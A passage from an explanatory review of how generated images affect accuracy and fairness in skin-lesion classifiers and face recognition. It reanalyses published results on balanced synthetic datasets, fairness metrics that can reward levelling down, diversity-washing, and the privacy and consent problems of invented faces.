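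The dark-skin images used to train the generator were selected with ITA, an automatic measure of skin tone. Attia and Mukherjee tried ITA on HAM10000 and found that it classed many images as dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion itself. The generator may therefore have learned partly from dim photographs of light skin.

Carrión and Norouzi (2026), in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, provide a better test. They used Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and similar numbers of patients with light, medium and dark skin. They generated some images with a diffusion model and made others by transplanting real lesions onto generated healthy skin. Classifiers then had to tell malignant from benign lesions in real photographs they had not seen:

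| Training images | Light | Medium | Dark | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 83.3 | 74.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 |
| Healthy skin and transplanted lesions | 82.1 | 78.4 | 82.9 | 81.2 |
| Diffusion images of disease | 86.3 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| All generated images | 88.9 | 84.1 | 86.0 | 86.4 |

Generated images helped patients with medium skin most, the group for which accuracy had been lowest. Accuracy on dark skin had been the highest, but it fell by 3.7 points with all the generated images and by 6.8 with transplanted lesions. Further training on real photographs raised overall accuracy to 90.9%.

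The researchers also used 364 expert-checked photographs from a second collection, Fitzpatrick17k, to see whether the gains carried over to other data. For dark skin, the classifiers were right on these numbers of test images:

| Training data | Test data | Real images | Generated images | Generated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k | Fitzpatrick17k | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
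| Fitzpatrick17k | DDI | 35 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| DDI | Fitzpatrick17k | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Both | Fitzpatrick17k | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Both | DDI | 36 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

(The paper gives percentages. These fit 11 and 40 dark-skin images, although it states 16 and 41.)

On dark skin, generated images alone never gave better results than real ones, and combining the two improved results in two cases and worsened them in two others. The abstract highlights a 13.9-point gain on Fitzpatrick17k after training on DDI, but none of that gain came from images of dark skin. With so few patients, most of these differences could be due to chance.

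### Pathology, chest X-rays and skin at other hospitals

The broadest study is by Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained diffusion models on three kinds of medical image, generated new images and trained classifiers on them, usually together with real ones. Where they told the generator which group to show, they requested equal numbers from each group but kept each disease as common as in the real data. They then tested the classifiers on data from other hospitals or countries:

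| Images | Measure | Relative gain on outside data | Gap on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node tissue | Accuracy in detecting cancer | 48.5% | Not reported |
| Chest X-rays | Area under the ROC curve, five conditions | 5.2% | Gap between sexes down 44.6% |
| Skin photographs | Share of high-risk conditions detected | 63.5% | Gap between sexes 7.5 times smaller |

Most of the gain for tissue images comes from comparison with a weak baseline that used no augmentation. Compared with a classifier trained with ordinary colour changes, the gain was 3.2%. For chest X-rays, the researchers gave the generator a diagnosis but no sex or race, so they did not narrow the gap by requesting more images of an underrepresented group. The gap more likely narrowed because the training images were more varied.

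The skin experiment deliberately limited the training set to at most 100 labelled images of one sex. That sex was more common in the external test data, from Australia, which increased the overall gain. The generator was also trained on unlabelled Australian photographs, so the population was not entirely new to it.

On data like the training set, the gap between racial groups shrank by 31.7% for X-rays, while the gap between skin tones shrank or stayed the same. These gaps could not be measured on outside data, because the X-rays had no race labels and the skin data had no skin-tone labels. The gains may not hold there. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that removing demographic shortcuts from a model narrowed gaps on data like its training set, but that this fairness did not carry over to data from other sources.

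### What dermatologists found in generated images

Three dermatologists each examined 488 skin images from Ktena and colleagues' generator and judged half of them good enough to diagnose. For those images, their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time. In a separate comparison, dermatologists agreed with their colleagues' diagnosis of real photographs 54% of the time. The usable generated images therefore showed their conditions about as clearly as real photographs did.

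Ghorbani and colleagues got a worse result when they asked two dermatologists to pick out the images that showed a given condition. The dermatologists found 61% of the relevant real images but only 45% of the generated ones. Both reviews report averages over all skin tones, so a generator that fails only on dark skin could go unnoticed.

Dermatologists told the StyleGAN2 melanomas from real ones with only 66.5% accuracy, but a realistic image may not show the disease it is labelled with. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Doctor Approved* that diffusion models often produce medically inaccurate skin images, which make classifiers worse. They had a dermatologist write a checklist for each disease, covering location, lesion type, shape, colour and texture, and used GPT-4o to score generated images against it. Retraining the generator on these scores led to a classifier that was 9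 points more accurate across 20 conditions. The colours on such a checklist would often have to be different for darker skin.

Doctors can also filter the images. Kumarasinghe and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Nagi and co-workers in which paediatric dermatologists approved or rejected each generated image. Training with only the approved images worked better than training with all the generated images or none. The gain was largest for patients with dark skin, but the comparison included only seven such patients.

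Expert review cannot detect an image that copies a real patient's photograph, because the copy will look medically correct. Copying is a particular risk for underrepresented groups, since the generator learns from few of their images. Ktena and colleagues list copying among the problems still to solve. Kumarasinghe and colleagues removed generated images that were too similar to a training photograph, but the images their method selected were still closer to real patients' photographs than randomly selected ones were.

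## Diffusion models and size-matched comparisons with real faces

Most of the recent sets of generated faces come from diffusion models rather than GANs. This change has made networks trained on invented people much more accurate. Researchers have also begun to train the same network on equal numbers of real and invented people, which makes the two kinds of training data easier to compare.

### From noise to a face

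A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes a photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha_t$ ranges from almost 1, which leaves the photograph nearly intact, to almost 0, which leaves almost only noise. The network receives $x_t$ and a description $c$ of the photograph, and training reduces the error in its estimate of the noise, $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$. To make a new image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes part of the estimated noise at each of several dozen steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, two generators discussed below, use a closely related method.

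In a text-to-image model, $c$ is a caption. Many training captions mention age, gender or ancestry, so using these words in a prompt influences the image. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), for example, used prompts such as "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female". A developer can request equal numbers of images for every group this way without retraining the generator.

The training loss of diffusion models may also explain part of their advantage over GANs. It is averaged over real photographs, so a model that fails on a scarce group has a higher loss on every photograph of that group. A GAN's loss doesn't directly penalize the generator for images it never makes. *VariFace* (Yeung, Teramoto and colleagues, 2024) attributes the limited variety of GAN faces to mode collapse. It also compiles results on five standard verification tests for training sets of 500,000 images.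 Two GAN sets, SynFace and ExFaceGAN, gave average accuracies of 67.9% and 80.2%, while two diffusion sets, IDiff-Face and DCFace, gave 88.2% and 89.6%. Real photographs from CASIA-WebFace gave 94.7%.

*SteerFace* (2026) found that a set of diffusion-generated faces can be varied and still differ on average from real photographs, which weakens recognition.

### Inventing people, then varying them

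A prompt cannot ensure that two images show the same invented person, so developers usually start by generating one image of each person, called a seed. An identity encoder, often a face recognition network, then turns the seed into an embedding, which a second generator uses to make more images of that person in other poses and lighting.

Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues used this procedure to build balanced training sets in *Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data* (2025). They combined seven age bands, two genders and four racial categories (White, Black, East Asian and Hispanic) into 56 groups of 200 faces each, for a total of 11,200 invented people. Hairstyle, glasses, lighting and type of camera varied at random. They gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux the same prompts, so differences between their faces came from the generators. For the second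 step, they used Arc2Face and four versions of another tool, IP-Adapter.

They then trained the same 50-layer network on each generated set and on several existing ones, with about 10,000 people in every set. One of the existing sets was a random subset of WebFace42M, a collection of real photographs from the web. They did not match the number of images per person, which was 22 in the WebFace subset and 33 in the generated set with the smallest gap.

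### A smaller gap with lower accuracy for everyone

The accuracies on RFW were as follows, with error ratios calculated from the group accuracies:

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio of highest to lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace subset, real | 81.80 | 84.20 | 90.12 | 85.12 | 85.31 | 3.03 | 1.84 |
| CASIA-WebFace, real | 87.40 | 85.07 | 92.13 | 87.60 | 88.05 | 2.56 | 1.90 |
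| Digi2Real, generated, not balanced | 77.52 | 76.82 | 82.97 | 78.63 | 78.98 | 2.39 | 1.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with Arc2Face | 78.17 | 78.45 | 81.42 | 77.73 | 78.94 | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with IP-Adapters | 74.60 | 74.58 | 77.18 | 75.43 | 75.45 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Flux with IP-Adapters | 68.25 | 71.45 | 74.12 | 69.25 | 70.77 | 2.25 | 1.23 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 with IP-Adapters had the smallest standard deviation in accuracy across groups, about a third of the WebFace subset's. But compared with the WebFace subset, accuracy fell by 7.2 points for African faces, 9.6 for Asian, 9.7 for Indian and 12.9 for Caucasian. The gap narrowed only because accuracy fell most for Caucasian faces, the group that had the highest accuracy. Even their accuracy, at 77.18%, was lower than the accuracy for African faces with real training data.

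Neither the standard deviation nor the error ratio shows this loss. A network that guessed at random would be right about half the time for every group, giving a standard deviation near 0 and a ratio near 1. The mean, in turn, doesn't show gaps between groups. The WebFace network's mean of 85.31% is much better than 75.45%, but the network made nearly twice as many errors on African faces as on Caucasian ones.

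Digi2Real and the Arc2Face set make a fairer comparison because their mean accuracies are almost the same. Training on the balanced Arc2Face set gave higher accuracy on African and Asian faces and lower accuracy on Caucasian and Indian ones. Balancing may have shifted accuracy between groups, although the two sets also differ in how the faces were generated. The researchers' prompts included no Indian people, and Indian faces had the lowest accuracy with the Arc2Face set but the second highest with both real sets.

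Balanced prompts did not ensure a small gap either. Flux received the same prompts as Stable Diffusion 3.5, but its set had twice the standard deviation and lower accuracy for every group. Korshunov and colleagues observed that the people Flux generated were more alike and that its pictures looked more like professional portraits.

### How many images of each person

The researchers also varied the number of Arc2Face images per person. The table gives average accuracy on five standard tests and the share of same-person pairs accepted on the harder IJB-B test, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000:

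| Images per person | Stable Diffusion 3.5, standard tests | Stable Diffusion 3.5, IJB-B | Flux, standard tests | Flux, IJB-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80.1 | 56.7 | 78.5 | 53.8 |
| 16 | 85.0 | 64.9 | 83.2 | 65.0 |
| 24 | 85.8 | 19.6 | 84.2 | 65.0 |
| 32 | 86.2 | 6.6 | 84.7 | 18.4 |

Adding images steadily improved results on the standard tests, but beyond a certain number the network failed on IJB-B. It failed mostly at strict thresholds. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the area under the ROC curve fell only from 97.4% to 96.8% between 16 and 32 images. A few pairs of different people with very similar embeddings can cause such a failure, because the threshold must be high enough to reject them.

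Increasing the number of images from 16 to 24 raised RFW accuracy for every group, by 1.0 to 2.0 points with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.5 to 1.5 points with Flux, and barely changed the standard deviation. But a network trained on the Stable Diffusion set with 24 images, which is the Arc2Face set in the RFW table, rejected 80% of same-person pairs on IJB-B, a failure that testing only on RFW would not have revealed.

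Some of these jumps may be due to chance in training. When Korshunov and colleagues randomly reduced DCFace from 54 images per person to 20, the share of pairs accepted on IJB-B fell from 77.0% to 0.1%, a drop they could not explain.

### VariFace and the effect of balance

To find out whether balance itself helps, researchers have to compare balanced and unbalanced sets from the same generator. Yeung and colleagues, who work at Sony, did this with VariFace. Their first diffusion model generates equal numbers of people by race and gender, with an added term that pushes the faces in each batch apart. Their second makes varied images of each person. They trained both models on CASIA-WebFace and report these accuracies on RFW:

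| Training set | Images | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, real | 0.5 million | 88.22 | 86.97 | 94.48 | 89.78 |
| VariFace without race and gender labels | 0.5 million | 86.50 | 83.65 | 93.55 | 89.12 |
| VariFace | 0.5 million | 88.95 | 87.33 | 92.95 | 89.88 |
| VariFace | 6 million | 93.63 | 91.80 | 95.90 | 93.32 |

Adding the labels raised accuracy by 2.5 points for African faces and 3.7 for Asian faces, but lowered it by 0.6 for Caucasian faces. This is good evidence that balancing generated faces can help the worst-served groups.

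The results are less impressive when VariFace is compared with a set of real photographs of the same size. VariFace beat the real set for all three minority categories, as Yeung and colleagues stress, but the gains were only 0.73, 0.36 and 0.10 points, small enough to be noise. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank by 1.89 points, but 1.53 of those points came from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces.

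Training on 6 million generated images gave higher accuracy than training on the real photographs for every group, with the largest gain for African faces. The generated set was twelve times as large as the real one. This is a fair comparison if the aim is to get the most from a fixed collection of photographs, but it does not show that an invented person is as useful for training as a real one.

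Korshunov and colleagues object that Yeung and colleagues did not test on IJB-B or the similar IJB-C, and that CASIA-WebFace is a weak baseline. In their own tests on IJB-B, a network trained on CASIA-WebFace accepted only 13.6% of same-person pairs, compared with 86.5% for one trained on the WebFace subset. The objection is fair for difficult photographs, but on RFW, training on CASIA-WebFace gave better results than training on the WebFace subset for all four groups, so matching it there is an achievement.

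### Mixing real and invented people

Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, tested a compromise. They took 5,000 real people from BUPT-Balancedface and added 5,000 invented ones, with equal numbers from each racial category in both halves. The published generated sets were far from balanced. A classifier labelled 8,290 of DCFace's 10,000 people as Caucasian and 252 as African, so the researchers had to generate most of the African faces themselves. The results on RFW, with error ratios recalculated from the accuracies, were:

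| Training set, 10,000 people | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Standard deviation | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, real, unbalanced | 87.45 | 86.31 | 93.95 | 89.45 | 2.91 | 2.26 |
| BUPT-Balancedface only | 72.68 | 75.93 | 79.35 | 79.15 | 2.72 | 1.32 |
| Half ExFaceGAN | 73.08 | 76.10 | 79.73 | 77.50 | 2.41 | 1.33 |
| Half DCFace | 78.58 | 79.96 | 86.38 | 83.61 | 3.06 | 1.57 |
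| Half IDiff-Face | 79.48 | 82.00 | 85.83 | 83.81 | 2.33 | 1.45 |

Replacing half of the real people with ones generated by IDiff-Face raised accuracy by 4.7 to 6.8 points in every category and slightly lowered the standard deviation. However, accuracy with the balanced real set was suspiciously low. It averaged 12.5 points less than with the same number of people from CASIA-WebFace, and Kolla and Savadamuthu had reached at least 94% in every category with the full BUPT-Balancedface. There may have been a problem with how the BUPT images were prepared, in which case almost any replacement would have helped.

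The effect on the gap was also unstable. Adding random image distortions during training raised the standard deviation for the IDiff-Face mix from 2.33 to 3.34. The researchers conclude in the abstract that balanced generated data left fairness unchanged or made it worse in nearly all the mixed sets.

An earlier paper, *If It's Not Enough, Make It So* (Atzori, Boutros and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of how much generated people improve accuracy. Training on 3,000 real people gave an average accuracy of 90.8% on the standard tests, compared with 89.6% for 10,000 people generated by DCFace. Adding 9,000 GAN-generated people to 1,000 real ones raised accuracy from 84.0% to 89.4%, but adding 5,000 to 5,000 real ones raised it only from 93.0% to 93.6%. Generated faces are therefore most useful to a developer with very few real photographs.

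### A competition score that can reward levelling down

Competitions have encouraged much of this work. FRCSyn (2024) invited teams to train recognition networks with generated faces, and ranked entries in its bias tasks by mean accuracy across demographic groups minus the standard deviation. The first edition allowed generated faces only from DCFace and GANDiffFace, which combines a GAN with a diffusion model and which Melzi and colleagues had used for fine-tuning. The second edition lifted this restriction (*Second FRCSyn-onGoing*, 2024).

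The score is better than the standard deviation alone. It gives Korshunov and colleagues' WebFace subset 82.28 and their set with the smallest gap 74.39, which is the right order. But it can still reward levelling down. Suppose that a network is 80% accurate for three groups and 90% for a fourth:

| Accuracy by group | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 90 | 82.5 | 4.3 | 78.2 |
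| 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |

Making the fourth group worse raises the score by 1.8 points and helps nobody.

### SynthFaces

A set released in October 2026 has the same problem in another form. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, trained a model to generate embeddings for a chosen race, gender and age, and used Arc2Face to turn them into faces. They trained a recognition network on 500,000 of these images and compared it with networks trained on two other generated sets, Vec2Face and HyperFace. For each racial group $g$, they divided the false non-match rate by the rate for everyone:

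$$\text{ratio}_g=\frac{\text{FNMR}_g}{\text{FNMR}_{\text{all}}}$$

At a false match rate of 0.1%, the results over five standard tests were:

| Training set | Average ratio for the worst-served group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SynthFaces | 1.10 | 76.4 |
| HyperFace | 1.28 | 88.4 |
| Vec2Face | 1.53 | 93.5 |

The SynthFaces network had the most equal results and by far the lowest accuracy. Its low accuracy limited how unequal the results could be, because no group's false non-match rate can exceed 100%, so the ratio of a group's rate to the overall rate cannot exceed $1/\text{FNMR}_{\text{all}}$. On CPLFW, a test with varied poses, the network was right on 67.9% of pairs. If that was its accuracy at the best threshold, it must have rejected at least 64% of same-person pairs at the strict threshold, and no group's ratio could have exceeded 1.56. On LFW, an easier test, the Vec2Face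 network had a ratio of 2.2 but was 99.3% accurate. Its worst-served group almost certainly had fewer errors than the average person did with SynthFaces, which was 91.3% accurate on that test.

On Balanced Faces in the Wild, the accuracy gap between groups was 4.3 points with SynthFaces, 6.8 with HyperFace and 8.7 with Vec2Face. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on the standard tests partly to balanced training and partly to an early stage of training. Balance is unlikely to be the main reason, since the balanced VariFace set gave 94.1% accuracy on the same tests with the same number of images.

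The researchers also found that adding demographic descriptions to prompts for Flux.2, a newer version of Flux, made the groups much more equal in size but the people more alike. The similarity between a face and its nearest neighbour among 1,000 averaged 0.80, compared with 0.25 for the researchers' own method. When cleaning real photographs, they had treated a similarity of 0.4 as a sign of duplicates, and by that standard many of the prompted faces show the same person.

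### Diversity-washing

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, use "diversity-washing" to describe generated data that only superficially answers criticism of an unrepresentative dataset. Their examples come from rendered 3D faces. Norman had used commercial software from Synthesis AI to build a test set for face recognition. When race was set to random, the software returned mostly white people, and it lacked variations for Asian and Middle Eastern people and Black women. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics has 100,000 faces based on scans of 511 people, of whom only 30 were Black men. Software can change the hair, expression and clothing on those 30 scans thousands of times, but the scans don't capture how much Black men's faces vary.

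Face sets generated by diffusion models can also come from real data with the same imbalance. Published estimates of the Indian share of CASIA-WebFace's 10,575 people range from 1.6% to 7.2%, or roughly 170 to 760 people. If VariFace's largest set divides its 60,000 people equally among RFW's four categories, about 15,000 of them are Indian.

Testing on real people is the best check, and VariFace's largest dataset raised accuracy on real Indian faces from 89.8% to 93.3%. The charge of diversity-washing is harder to rebut when the test images are also generated, because the training and test sets can then lack the same variety without anyone noticing.

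### Are invented faces private?

Pavel Korshunov told Science News that "there's no problem with privacy" as long as the generator does not accidentally output a real person's face. This does happen. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) compared six generated datasets with the photographs used to train their generators, and found images in all six that revealed information about real people. Some generated faces will inevitably resemble real ones by chance, and *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) proposes a way to account for this. Karpukhin and colleagues measured how far their invented people were from the nearest real ones, but claim no formal privacy guarantee. An average distance can also look safe even if a few faces are copies.

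Even if a generator never copied anyone, the people in its training images may not have consented to their use. Science News reports that generators need only thousands of real images, far fewer than the millions needed to train a recognition network directly. That is true of some generators, but the study it describes used Arc2Face, which relies on an identity encoder trained on the roughly 42 million face images in WebFace42M, and IP-Adapters, which rely on encoders trained on web collections such as LAION-2B. The smaller generators also raise the consent problem. Yeung and colleagues write that developers should avoid training recognition networks on scraped faces, but they trained both VariFace generators and their identity encoder on CASIA-WebFace, which is scraped, so that they could compare their results with earlier work.

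Generated faces let a developer share a training set without circulating more named photographs of real people, but they also make misuse harder to trace. Whitney and Norman point out that the US Federal Trade Commission has made companies, including the photo app Everalbum, delete models trained on data they collected deceptively. If a company trains a generator on photographs collected this way and then trains its product on the generator's output, investigators have to reconstruct an extra step, often from poor records, and the people photographed may never learn that the product depends on their faces.

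Training on faces rendered from 3D scans avoids scraped photographs but lowers accuracy. Yeung and colleagues found that training on DigiFace, a set of 500,000 rendered images, gave an average accuracy of 63.8% on RFW, compared with 89.9% for real photographs. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) lists generating faces without real data at any stage as future work. Korshunov and colleagues plan to train on generated faces first and then on real photographs obtained with consent. Their networks would still depend on scraped faces unless the generators and identity encoders were also trained on photographs obtained with consent.
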